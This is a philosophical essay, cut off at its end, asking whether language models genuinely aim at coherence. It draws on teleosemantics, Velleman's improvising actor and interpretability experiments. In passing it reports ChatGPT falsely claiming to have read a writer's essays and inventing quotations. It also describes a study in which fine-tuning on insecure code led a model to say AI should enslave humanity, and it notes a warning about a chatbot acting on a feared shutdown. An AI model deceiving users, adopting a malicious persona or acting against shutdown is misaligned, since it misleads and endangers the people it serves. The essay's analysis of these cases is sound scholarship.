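Many hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of a wasp but no sting. Birds that learn to avoid wasps also avoid the flies. Natural selection kept the bands because birds mistook the flies for wasps, so the bands have the function of resembling a wasp's, but nothing about the fly has the function of stinging. If a language model is to coherent writers what the hoverfly is to wasps, the ambitious reading of premise 3 is correct.

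The comparison fits preference training better than pretraining. A hoverfly has two wings and a wasp has four, but the hoverfly's disguise works as long as birds don't count wings. In preference training, the raters are in the birds' position. If they can't tell a real check from a sentence that merely sounds like one, training will preserve the imitation.

A fly that mimics a wasp only has to fool birds, but pretraining penalizes a model even for differences from its training text that are too small for any reader to notice. A fly that had to match a wasp in everything, including what happens to a bird that bites it, would need a sting. Text that matches coherent text closely enough is also coherent itself, whereas a fly with a wasp's bands is still harmless. The remaining doubt is whether the model producing the text aims at coherence.

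An actor playing Macbeth plots to get the Scottish crown, though he doesn't want it himself. Macbeth's ambition explains what the actor does on stage, even when another actor misses a cue and he has to improvise. But the ambition is only part of the pretence, so he uses a blunt dagger and stops plotting when the play ends. There are some things, though, that an actor can't merely pretend to do. To play a man who is whispering, he has to whisper, and to improvise the part of a lucid barrister, he has to say lucid things. He then really is trying to speak coherently, but only because the part calls for it, and he will try just as hard to ramble if he plays a rambling drunk the next night.

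A joiner's apprentice copies the way her master cuts a dovetail, the interlocking joint at the corner of a drawer. At first she may not know why the tails flare outwards. If she keeps cutting them that way because it holds drawers together, the flare has the same purpose in her work as in his. She may also have picked up his habit of tapping the chisel twice before each cut. If the tapping had no purpose for him, it has none for her, even though she copied it just as faithfully. Whether a model's copied habits have a purpose therefore depends on why it copied them, however exact the copying was.

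### Copies that keep their purpose

Millikan reserves the basic kind of function for things produced by something like copying. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) says that an act reproduces earlier acts if its form depended on theirs, so that it would have differed in a corresponding way if they had been different. The copying may be direct, or it may happen through training and instruction. Likeness alone isn't enough, so a woman who happens to wear black to a funeral without knowing the custom isn't following it. When somebody raises a hand at a meeting, whether she is voting or asking to speak depends on which earlier hand-raisings served as models for hers.

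Copied things form families, and the members of a family have a function if the copying has continued because of something that members do. In *Biofunctions* (2021), Millikan adds that a badly made copy keeps the function of its family. A word mispronounced so badly that nobody understands it still has the function of the word the speaker was trying to say. But a copy can't inherit a function that its family lacks, and Millikan notes that people imitate many patterns blindly and not for anything the patterns do, as with the double tap of the chisel.

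A hoverfly's bands can depend on the wasp's without sharing their function. If wasps had been green, birds would have learned to avoid green insects, and hoverflies might well have ended up green. But a hoverfly inherits its bands from earlier hoverflies, whose bands lasted because they deceived birds, so its bands have a different function from the wasp's.

The words a language model writes belong to the same family as the human words they copy. If English writers had always put "nevertheless" where they now put "however", models would write "nevertheless" there too. Writers have kept using "however" because readers take it as a sign that a contrast is coming. On Millikan's account, a "however" in a model's answer therefore has the function of signaling a contrast.

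In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that models' sentences are meaningful even if no mental state lies behind them. He uses Millikan's theory because it traces a word's meaning to its lineage. He compares a model with an ant whose trail on a beach happens to spell out "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant's trail is a coincidence, so the function of the words does nothing to explain its shape, but that function does help explain why a model produces a word. He also contrasts the model with a much simpler program that picks each word based only on the word before it. He thinks the simple program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people used a word, whereas pretraining makes a large model sensitive to the reasons.

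This contrast is a matter of degree. Writers found "however" useful because of its function, which explains how often the simple program writes it after a full stop. The function doesn't explain where the program writes the word, because it does so whether or not a contradiction has occurred. A large model mostly writes "however" where something contrary follows, since that is where people put it. Grindrod concedes that a word's function explains a model's use of it, though in an unusual, non-human way, through the statistical analysis of an enormous record of use.

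### From words to aims

A speaker can use words without sharing their usual function. In Millikan's example, somebody says "Open the door" in a skit, or because she has misunderstood the English words, and doesn't want the door open. Her utterance has two opposing functions. One comes from the history of the words, which people have kept using because hearers often do what they are told. The other comes from her intention, which gets its function from the mental mechanisms that produced it. Likewise, if the network that wrote "however" has a purpose, that purpose must come from whatever in the network produced the word, not from the word's history in English. *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* makes the related criticism that her account explains why signs persist and spread, but also needs to explain the psychological mechanisms at work when somebody uses one.

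Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also separate questions about language from questions about the system that produces it. They hold that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary English meanings even if the chatbot intends nothing by them. One of their examples is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose some for a literary agent. It praised the essays, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it said that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić point out that its answers were nevertheless coherent by the ordinary standards for text, since they addressed her questions and linked causes to effects.

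Millikan's account extends a little beyond single words, because people also copy whole practices. One such practice is repairing a contradiction, in which a speaker points out the conflict, withdraws one statement and supplies the right one. Speakers have kept doing this because it prevents their hearers from ending up with a false belief or none. A model that learned the pattern from their writing produces a copy of it, and the copy inherits the function. The answer about the river in Braunschweig, which withdrew the Oder but never named the Oker, is then like the mispronounced word. It falls short of a standard that belongs to the act itself, whatever its readers want.

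The ambitious reading of premise 3 is too strong, because this kind of copying passes on something that can succeed or fail. The repair therefore has an aim in the broad sense. But this establishes little, since a parrot that had learned to say "Sorry, I meant Tuesday" would inherit the same function without caring whether the day was right. As with the raised hand, it is also unclear which family a given repair belongs to. Some of the "wait"s in a model's training text come from people who had noticed a mistake. Others come from novelists and essayists who planned the mistake to stage its discovery, and those serve to hold a reader's interest.

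### Inferring the author

A parrot can repeat a phrase without knowing anything about the speaker, but predicting a whole document is more demanding. This is the basis of an influential argument that pretraining gives models some grasp of writers' goals as well as their words.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), written when models still made frequent blunders, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed that they sometimes infer a partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. Andreas also claimed that this picture affects what a model writes, the way a person's intentions affect what she says.

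He illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements that its one author believes, but no label shows which group she belongs to. If the lists are equally long and don't overlap, a reader can still infer a lot about her beliefs. After five statements that all come from list A, the odds are 32 to 1 that she believes only list A, since someone who drew equally from both lists would produce such a run only once in 32 articles. The chance that the next statement comes from list B is then 1 in 66. A reader who didn't keep track of the author would put it at one in two.

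Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple statistical test on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. If each token stood for one statement, that is about the highest accuracy possible, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe everything would draw all five statements from the same list by chance. When he set the network's initial state to the average for authors of type A, 89 per cent of the articles it wrote contained only statements from list A. Without this change, the network wrote 31 per cent of its articles like an A author and 33 per cent like a B author, and 36 per cent mixed the lists, as only authors who believe everything do.

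The network had learned to be only as coherent as the author it was portraying, and about a third of the time that meant contradicting itself. Andreas likewise said the network as a whole was clearly not an agent, because it did not stick to one set of beliefs from one article to the next.

He acknowledged that his evidence from real models was more limited. In one case, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on 82 million product reviews. One unit in it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Another case used questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully after an ordinary introduction, 58 per cent when the introduction credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20 per cent when it contained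 conspiracy theories. The introductions didn't help with the questions, so the model seems to have adjusted its truthfulness to the apparent author. The results are also compatible with a simpler explanation, that careful-sounding text tends to occur with accurate text.

### One character among many

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave this picture its best-known form in *Nature* in 2023. They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can say its character is sorry or wants to help without attributing regret or desire to the model. They illustrated the difference with the game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot also answers questions, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. It never chose an object, and each answer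 only had to be consistent with the earlier ones. On their view, a pretrained model has no true voice underneath its characters.

Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account could do real harm while playing a character who fears being shut down. Even then, the coherence of its answers would belong to the character, and would not show that the chatbot itself aimed at coherence.

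Later training complicates this, because developers use it to influence which role the model plays. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a "persona selection model", in which pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues supports the idea. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives users insecure computer code without warning them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The natural explanation is that the first set of examples suggested a malicious character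 and the second a helpful one. The result might instead reflect some general tendency towards harm that doesn't amount to a character.

If the account is right, later training selects among rival characters, which can give the imitated coherence a second source of purpose. Suppose a theatre tries out several versions of a detective and keeps the one who never loses track of the clues, because audiences enjoy following his reasoning. The actor copied this trait from real detectives, but it is now in the show because audiences like it. In the same way, if raters favoured the consistent assistant for its consistency, consistency would be part of what the character is for. But if they favoured it for its warmth, and the warm characters in the training text were mostly careful speakers, there was selection *of* consistency but not *for* it.

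### A goal that steers

Whether the goals of such a character are still only modelled depends on how modelling a goal differs from having one. Suppose engineers train a device to predict which way a taxi driver will turn next, and to do this well it has to work out where she is going. While she drives, its estimate of her destination is only a model of her goal. Halfway through a journey, she gets out and the engineers connect the device to the steering wheel. The taxi continues to the station where she was heading, taking another road when one is closed, as she would have done. The destination that the device inferred now explains the taxi's turns. Software connects a language model to the text in a similar way when it picks each word from the model's forecast and adds it.

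Suppose a device drives a taxi by inferring where its usual driver would be heading and steering as she would. If she often takes a wrong turn by the cathedral on the way to the station, the taxi will make the same mistake about as often as she did. A device trained to reach the station would have lost the habit. An inferred goal can therefore steer a system while remaining someone else's, and a good way to tell is to look at how the system handles that person's mistakes. A pretrained network that portrays a muddled speaker will contradict itself about as often as he would. It continues in character whichever author it imitates, so staying in character is more plausibly the network's own standard than coherence is.

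A finished chatbot is more likely to pass this test than a model with only pretraining. If it keeps repairing contradictions even when the text so far suggests a careless author, its coherence doesn't depend on the author it has inferred. The models that corrected planted errors in mathematical solutions did something similar, but this is only partial evidence, because mathematical text also includes authors who catch their own mistakes.

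### Velleman's improvising actor

Even so, there is a serious case that enacting an aim is close to having it. Velleman builds his picture of an agent by starting with an actor and changing him step by step. The first is a method actor, who works up real grief and then lets it out in the way his character would cry. The second is an improviser, who has no script and must choose actions that make sense for his character. The third is an improviser who plays his actual self in his actual circumstances. In *Reflecting* (2009), Velleman describes these changes as removing two kinds of "doubleness". The player is no longer distinct from the character, or from the audience, because he performs first of all for himself. The result is an ordinary person doing something intentionally.

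Velleman's agent still enacts a role. In a reply to the philosopher Tamar Schapiro, Velleman says that the agent isn't inauthentic if he really is the character and doesn't just act like him. He may already have the character's traits, or he may acquire them by acting them out. Velleman points to many psychological experiments in which people came to believe things that experimenters had induced them to assert, or displayed emotions that experimenters had led them to think they felt. For people, then, imitating a coherent person can be a way of becoming one, though it doesn't always work. Someone who wrongly thinks he is brave may try to act bravely and find that he can't, which Velleman treats as weakness of will.

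Velleman's improviser plays a character who has the improviser's own motives and circumstances, which removes the split between player and character. A chatbot does not meet this condition just because, on Shanahan's view, there is no true self behind its role. ChatGPT's claim to Guinzburg that it was reading every word suited the role of literary adviser but was false of the system. A programming model is closer to Velleman's improviser when it states that it will run the tests, runs them and then reports which ones failed, because its account of itself matches what it does. Reinforcement learning on long tasks encourages this match to some extent, since a program is less likely to pass the final check if the model only claimed to have tested it.

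The split between performer and audience is harder to remove. A network takes in its own words, so in a limited sense it follows its own performance. But preference training shapes that performance to suit raters, who watch it as a theatre audience would. Velleman observes in *Meaning* (2015) that a stage improviser tries to make a good story as well as psychological sense. Much of the text models learn from is stories, and an answer that goes wrong and then recovers makes a better story than one that was right all along. If a model wrote "wait" where there was no mistake to correct, that would be one sign that it was shaping its answer into a good story.

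Velleman's improviser has a conception of who he is, and he uses it to decide what would make sense for him to do next. A model might do everything it says it will do, and stay consistent even when no rater is watching, because people in the stories it imitates act that way. It would have Velleman's aim only if something inside the network served as its conception of itself and guided what it did.

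## Must an aim be represented, or can it be merely functional?

An aim at coherence in a language model could be represented, as in Velleman's improviser, who represents himself and steers by that representation, or merely functional, as in a heart, which is for pumping blood but represents nothing. Philosophers have debated this choice mainly in connection with belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the claim in 1973 that belief aims at truth. Philosophers still disagree about whether this means that believers intend to believe truths, that their minds have the function of producing true beliefs, or that a rule requires them to believe truths.

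### How belief aims at truth

People can treat something as true without believing it. A detective may assume for the sake of argument that the butler was in the garden, and a child pretending to be an elephant may treat a chair as a pail of water. Velleman calls this attitude acceptance. On his theory, belief is acceptance with the aim of accepting something only if it is true. The detective's assumption doesn't have that aim, and he can keep it for as long as it helps him think.

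*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a course handout on the theory, describes two ways of having this aim. A person can be guided by an intention to accept a statement only if it is true, as a careful juror is when she rechecks the evidence. Or a cognitive system can regulate what she accepts without any intention, provided that natural selection, education or both designed it to ensure that she accepts only truths. For example, somebody who looks out of the window and sees rain comes to believe that it is raining without intending anything about truth. Velleman has to allow for this second way because people form most of their beliefs automatically. On his theory, therefore, a function is enough for an aim, even if the believer doesn't represent truth as a target.

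Alexander Bird (2019) explains the aim of belief by function alone. He argues that belief has an aim because the cognitive systems that produce beliefs have a function, and that a belief is correct when the system producing it is working properly.

If we extend Velleman's theory to coherence, a model aims at coherence when its writing is governed by a system that training shaped to keep text coherent. The part of a pretrained network that tracks consistency doesn't qualify, because training shaped it to predict text rather than to keep it coherent. Preference training could produce a system that does.

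Such a system would not have to succeed every time. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that a belief must be subject to mechanisms designed to make it true, but that other mechanisms may interfere with them. Belief can therefore aim at truth even though evolution may have disposed people to see predators that aren't there and to overestimate their own popularity. A vain man's belief that everybody likes him will usually still weaken if he stops getting invitations. Similarly, a model might contradict itself to please a user because a disposition to agree overrode a system for coherence.

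The handout also gives an example, credited to Rosen, of a history teacher who tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil tries to imagine only what is true, but doesn't thereby believe it. This is a problem for Velleman's definition of belief, but it doesn't show that a function or an intention falls short of an aim, because the pupil's imagining does seem to aim at truth.

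### Can the aim of action belong to a part of the agent?

In the introduction to his collected papers on practical reason, Velleman said that the aims of both belief and action could belong to "sub-personal" systems, meaning parts of a person and not the person. Criticism by the philosopher Nadeem Hussain and others led him to reconsider this for action. A man can feel detached from his nose swelling near a cat or his palms sweating among strangers, and he may dislike both. If the drive to act intelligibly were a similar mechanism, he could feel just as detached from it, and it would be hard to see why its workings should count as his own reasoning.

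Velleman now says he was "too hasty" to place the aim of action in a sub-personal system. He argues that nobody can step back from the drive to make sense of things, because stepping back to reflect already depends on that drive. He compares it to the point between your eyes from which you see everything, which you can look at in a mirror but only while still looking from it. In his view, this drive is functionally the agent, because the behaviour it guides counts as the agent's own doing.

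But Velleman still denies that the aim is one of the agent's ends. An end, in his sense, is something an agent understands himself as pursuing and can use to justify what he does. So he thinks the aim of action must belong to the whole agent, though the agent need not represent it as a goal. A model whose coherence depended on one isolated mechanism would be like the man with the allergic nose. To be closer to Velleman's agent, the model would have to rely on the same drive in judging its answers as in writing them.

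### The dilemma about wishful thinking

The philosopher Nishi Shah raised a difficulty for the functional account of belief. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, illustrate it with a president who asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. A listener who wonders "Should I believe that?" immediately asks whether it is true, not whether believing it would be to his advantage. Shah and Velleman call this feature transparency. Assumptions lack it, since a detective can decide whether to assume that the butler was in the garden without settling whether he was there.

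Suppose a man believes his novel is good, partly because the evidence supports this and partly because he would like it to be true. A theory of belief needs a standard for how strongly a state must respond to evidence to count as a belief. If a weak response is enough, his opinion of the novel counts as a belief, as it should. But a weak response doesn't explain transparency, because he could then weigh his wishes against the evidence when he asks himself what to believe. If a belief must respond only to evidence, that explains why his wishes can't count, but then his opinion of the novel isn't a belief.

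Shah and Velleman accept the weak response and explain transparency separately. They hold that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks what to believe uses this concept and so applies the standard. Wishful thinking can still influence people because many beliefs form without use of the concept. Velleman had previously tried to derive the standard from how the mind regulates beliefs, but he gave this up after Shah objected that how an attitude is regulated doesn't settle how it *ought* to turn out.

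The dilemma is much less serious for coherence, because there is less to explain. A novelist deciding what to write next may consider whether a sentence fits, but she may also consider whether it is funny, or whether her drunk character would make sense. She can knowingly choose a sentence that doesn't fit, so a theory of her aim doesn't need to explain why only coherence counts. A person giving an account of real events can't sincerely say that her train left at six and also at nine, which is something like transparency. But truth explains this, because the train can't have left at both times. A weak functional aim, which competes with other influences and sometimes loses, is therefore easier to defend for coherence than for belief.

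Shah and Velleman's own solution would require more of a model. The model would have to classify what it was writing as, say, a factual account, and apply the standard that factual accounts should not contradict themselves. A model that repairs contradictions in its own answers but leaves them in the speech of a confused character behaves as if it did this. However, imitating careful and confused people would produce the same pattern.

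Velleman makes a claim about action that resembles transparency. In his replies, he says that whether to do what makes sense isn't an open question for anyone deciding what to do. Someone who stopped caring whether his behaviour made sense would no longer be deciding or acting as an agent. Velleman grants that people almost universally accept truth as the standard for belief, and that they may not accept his standard for action in the same way. In its favour, he points out that people often justify what they do without citing a goal. For example, a man asked why he is whistling says that he is happy. This shows that people explain themselves by more than their goals, but they might do so without any standing drive to be intelligible.

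### Can one aim at truth without a norm?

In *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen (2013) defends the view that belief aims at truth, without appealing to a built-in standard. He had earlier replied to Shah that although people's beliefs in general respond only weakly to evidence, people can be strict when they deliberate, guided only by truth as far as they know. He still thinks this reply escapes Shah's dilemma, but he now prefers an explanation that doesn't depend on the concept of belief.

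The explanation starts from the principle that nobody can do something with an aim while aware that doing it won't further that aim. If a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, and adds that he knows it does nothing for his health, we doubt one of the two statements. The aim of deciding whether something is true is to get the answer right, so someone who knowingly used an irrelevant consideration to decide it would not really be trying to decide it. The principle concerns only what people are aware of, so a wish can still influence the novelist's opinion of his book as long as he doesn't notice the influence.

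This explains transparency if the question "What should I believe?" usually just means "What is true?" Steglich-Petersen gives the example of Bob, who finds one weather service reporting sun on the Costa Brava and another reporting cloud. When Bob wonders what to believe, he is wondering about the weather. In another case, Bob asks himself whether it might be good to believe in an afterlife despite the lack of evidence. He can weigh how comforting the belief would be, and his question doesn't turn at once into one about truth. But deciding that the belief would be comforting doesn't give him the belief. The two cases support the explanation well, since transparency is present when Bob wants to know a fact but not when he is asking about belief itself.

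The principle also distinguishes two ways a model can be incoherent. If the model doesn't register that it has contradicted itself, the contradiction is no evidence against an aim at coherence, just as an unnoticed wish is no evidence that the novelist doesn't care about the truth. If it does register the contradiction and uses that information to contradict itself as often as the speaker it is imitating would, as a pretrained network would with the muddled speaker, it isn't aiming at coherence in that passage. Registering a contradiction in an internal state may fall well short of being aware of it, so Steglich-Petersen's principle applies here only by analogy.

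In *Does Belief Have an Aim?* (2003), David Owens doubts that belief has a purpose in the way guessing does. A person who guesses intends to guess correctly, and she balances this against her other purposes. On a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, it is sensible to guess the world's population with no evidence, because saying nothing is certain to lose the money. But nobody can form a belief about the population for the sake of the prize. Steglich-Petersen could reply that the purpose belongs to the activity of deciding what is true, and that perception can produce a belief without any such activity.

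A language model is in some ways more like the contestant than the believer. The software always picks a next token, even when none fits well, so the model can't wait until it has found something coherent to write. An aim at coherence would therefore have to work alongside other pressures, as the contestant's aim at truth does. Whether the model is always coherent would be weaker evidence of that aim than what it does when a coherent continuation is available but something else, such as agreeing with the user, favors a less coherent one.

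### A function without an "ought"

In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), David Papineau denies that belief has any norms of its own. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about diseases, he argues, but for an ordinary moral reason: patients' lives depend on them. There is nothing wrong with a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn if nobody will ever act on it or hear about it. He grants that we would call such a belief "unjustified" if it came from a wild guess, but he compares this to calling a chess move "best". It doesn't follow that a player ought to make the best move if he doesn't care about winning and winning would badly upset his opponent.

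Papineau still thinks that belief aims at truth, but he explains the aim by biological function. He means selected functions, and an effect that selection favoured need not be good. His example is blinking. If a man bets that he won't blink when something flies towards his eye, and then blinks, his reflex has worked properly even though he loses his money. Likewise, if a user asks a model for nonsense and gets a sensible paragraph, a mechanism for coherence may have worked properly even though the model failed the user.

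Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers" to separate belief from any norm. They have mental states whose function is to track the truth, and these states respond to perception and guide action as our beliefs do. But the schmelievers neither have nor feel bound by a general rule that such states should be true. Whether or not we call these states beliefs, he holds that the schmelievers do nothing wrong when they make a mistake that harms nobody.

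A language model might be in a similar position with respect to coherence. Parts of it could have the function of keeping its text consistent even if it had no grasp of any rule that text ought to be consistent. The rule would matter if we wanted to blame the model for a contradiction, but not for whether the model has an aim in the broad sense, since a function is enough for that. Papineau's view thus removes one reason for doubting that a functional aim is real, the suspicion that it couldn't establish what the model ought to do, because a function doesn't have to establish that.

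### The case for requiring a representation

One may still doubt that a system with a function has an aim. When a heart stops, it has failed, but nothing in it compares its stillness with beating. A traveller looking for the station in a strange town, by contrast, compares the street in front of her with her idea of the station, and turns back when they don't match. Without that idea, she would only be walking about. On this view, a system has an aim only if it contains a state that represents the target, can compare what it has produced with the target, and acts on the difference.

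Requiring that an aim be represented has the advantage of covering aims that nothing has ever achieved. A traveller may turn left to look for a station that closed before she was born, and no earlier success explains why she does. Similarly, a user might tell a model that Wednesday comes before Tuesday in a certain story and ask it to keep the dates consistent. Training can't have selected for following that rule. A general mechanism for consistency could have the derived function of following it, but the model would still need some state that held the rule.

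An act can also be subject to a standard of success that the agent isn't aiming to meet. Owens points out that a false assertion is incorrect, yet liars make false assertions on purpose. Velleman similarly notes that a contribution to a symposium on a book fails by the usual standard if it ignores what the book says, but someone can contribute without aiming to discuss what it says. So we can correctly judge a model's answer incoherent even if the model wasn't aiming at coherence.

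Requiring every aim to be represented goes too far. The woman who sees rain and believes that it is raining doesn't compare her belief with a representation of truth, so under this requirement most human beliefs wouldn't aim at truth. Human conversation wouldn't aim at coherence either, since people rarely think about being coherent when they talk, though they mostly are. The requirement is more plausible for goals that a system can pursue in new circumstances, and for desires and intentions, which seem to be *about* something. It also leaves open what makes an internal state stand for a target, a question to which teleosemantics offers an answer by explaining representation in terms of function.

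### Desires as states with a function

According to Papineau, each type of desire has the function of generating actions that lead to a specific outcome, such as getting food, drinking fine wine or watching Tottenham Hotspur play football. The function of beliefs is to carry information about the world that helps whichever desires are active to select the right actions, not to produce outcomes of their own. On the teleosemantic account, a desire represents the outcome that it has the function of bringing about. On Millikan's similar theory, a desire can have the function of producing a result that it never produces, just as sperm cells have the function of fertilising an egg although most never do.

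Papineau argues that the desire to support Tottenham Hotspur could have a biological function even though nobody has genes for it, because learned and derived functions also count as biological.

The account needs some restriction, because Papineau himself notes that selection favoured certain hormones because they make people act aggressively in competition. If every state with the function of producing a result were a desire for that result, these hormones would be desires for aggression. A natural restriction is to require the division of labour he describes between beliefs and desires. A thirsty woman turns on the tap at home but kneels beside a stream on a walk, because her thirst combines with her beliefs about where the water is. She could use the same beliefs to wash her hands. The hormone doesn't combine with information in this way to select between ways of being aggressive.

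Under this division, the part of a pretrained language model that registers which continuation would fit the earlier text works like a belief, because it supplies information and has no result of its own to bring about. To have a desire for coherence, the model would also need a state that, when active, made it use this information to keep its text consistent. That state would represent coherence because its function was to bring coherence about, so it wouldn't need to contain a picture of coherent text or anything like the word "coherence".

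A pretrained network may contain a state that looks just like an aim at coherence, because it makes consistent continuations more likely when the network continues a careful witness's testimony. But if pretraining kept that state because it helped the network match the writer, the state represents a match with the writer and not coherence. Later preference training could change the state's function, and with it what the state represents, so two networks could contain similar states that represent different things.

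### Regulation without a represented target

Some systems between a heart and a traveller correct themselves without containing an explicit statement of their goal. An old-fashioned room thermostat has two bonded strips of different metals. The metals expand at different rates, so the double strip bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. As the room warms up, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The strip regulates the temperature by bending, which does the jobs of measuring the room, looking up the target and comparing the two in a single step.

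One could say that the position of a thermostat's contact represents the target temperature, since turning the dial moves the contact and changes the temperature the thermostat maintains. Whether that position counts as a representation depends on how much we require of one. An electric kettle has no adjustable target. Steam heats a small metal disc, which snaps into a different shape and cuts off the power at a temperature fixed by the disc's metal and shape. But both devices continue or stop depending on the result of their own action, which a heart muscle cell doesn't do by contracting.

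A reader can regulate her reading in a richer way. Suppose a story's narrator says he caught the six o'clock train, and a page later he is on the platform at nine, still waiting for it. The reader stops and looks back, perhaps before she can say what is wrong. She was following the story and keeping track of the man, the train and the time, not checking for contradictions, and she stopped because the new sentence didn't fit. She represented the events but didn't represent coherence as a target, yet coherence still affected what she did.

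The thermostat responds to a single quantity, while the reader would also have stumbled at a dead character who speaks or a house that changes colour between chapters. Because she would react to such different errors, her reaction is hard to explain as a collection of separate tricks. Yet she may have no opinion about what these cases have in common. Velleman similarly holds that a consideration can influence an agent in the way reasons do without the agent thinking of it as a reason, which is how people can sincerely list their reasons and then act against the list.

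Good regulation can leave some contradictions unresolved for a time. Owens notes that discovering a contradiction among our beliefs shows only that at least one of them is false, not which one. If none has conspicuously weak support, it can be reasonable to keep them all for the time being. So a model that writes that two witnesses give different times, and that it can't tell which is right, has responded to the contradiction as well as one that picks a time. Picking one at random and apologising for the other would be a poorer response.

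For coherence within a single text, it seems most reasonable to look for the kind of regulation a reader shows when she stumbles over something in a story that doesn't fit. This is more than a function, because the system itself responds when something goes wrong. It doesn't require the system to think about coherence, which would be odd to demand when fluent speakers don't do it either. It would not be enough for Velleman's aim, though, because the reader's stumble concerns the story and not her own conduct.

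### Conditions that one could check

Each grade of aim requires something different from a model. All the conditions concern producing coherent text, because a model could detect contradictions perfectly without aiming to avoid them.

1. A selected function requires a part of the network that makes coherent text more likely, and that training kept for this reason. Disabling the part should lead to more contradictions. Further training with a reward that ignores contradictions should tend to weaken it, unless it also earns its place in some other way.
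2. Regulation requires an internal state that changes when the text contradicts itself, whatever the wording, and that influences what the model writes next. If researchers plant an error and suppress this state, the model should stop repairing the error.
3. A goal requires the whole model to reach coherence by different routes. If software prevents it from writing "however" or "wait", it should correct itself in other words or avoid the contradiction earlier. It should also do this when the text so far suggests a careless author. Training that scored whole answers would be further evidence.
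4. A desire requires a state that researchers can strengthen or weaken without affecting how well the model detects contradictions. When the state is strong, the model should use what it detects to keep many kinds of text consistent. When it is weak, the model should still detect contradictions but leave them standing. Training must also have kept the state for producing coherence and not merely for matching careful writers.
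5. An intention requires the model to settle on something in particular, such as avoiding a certain drug for a certain patient, and to keep to it in later turns unless it learns of a reason to change. An internal state that stands for the plan must cause the later checks. If researchers remove that state, the checks should stop even though the words announcing the plan are still in the conversation.
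6. Velleman's aim requires a state that represents the model as the one doing the writing. Changing that state should change which actions the model treats as making sense for it, and what it then does.

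## What do experiments inside language models show about an aim at coherence?

Researchers can look inside a language model more thoroughly than inside a person. They can record its activations, which are all the numbers the network computes while it writes, then change some of them and run the sentence again. The network computes activations in layers, each working on the results of earlier ones, and the last layer predicts the next token. If a model has an internal state that regulates its text or represents an aim, that state is a pattern in its activations.

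An internal pattern that merely accompanies coherent text is little evidence of an aim, since it could be a by-product. To count as evidence, the pattern should encode a target before the model writes, change the text when researchers alter the pattern, and cause the model to correct contradictions. The hardest test is a case where a contradiction is the more probable continuation, because a network that only predicts would write the contradiction. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence about targets, some about correction, and very little about this last case.

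### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model chose each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked the rhyme first and wrote towards it.

A single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated calculations, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the network, called a cross-layer transcoder, that does roughly the same work using components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* explains that they then looked at what made each feature active. Some features corresponded to a particular word, such as "rabbit", and others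 to a kind of output, such as a word beginning with D.

The "rabbit" feature was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. According to Anthropic, when the researchers suppressed the feature at that point, the model ended the second line with "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

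This is strong evidence that the model plans, since the pattern represents a word several words ahead and changing the pattern changes the line. But the pattern doesn't represent coherence. The "green" line is better evidence about coherence, because the researchers chose its last word and the model still wrote a line that led up to it sensibly. Some other part of the network must fit the line to whatever ending it is given. That part might have the function of keeping text coherent, or it might just reflect how people's lines usually lead up to their last words.

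Planning doesn't require any training beyond prediction. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter writing as one of the researchers gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict "An" rather than "A", the network has to work out that the word after it begins with a vowel. So pretraining rewards looking ahead, but only to improve the prediction of the current word. The rhyme experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had also been through later training, so it can't show which stage produced the plan. Repeating the experiment on the same network before its later training would help.

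Some plans may cover a whole reply. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Using only the activations just before the first word of a reply, the probes could predict features of the whole reply, such as its length or which animal a story would be about.

But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Williams gives an example from Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that happens to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to their colour. The rhyme experiment is better evidence that the network uses the information, because the researchers changed the pattern and got a different line.

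### Finishing the sentence

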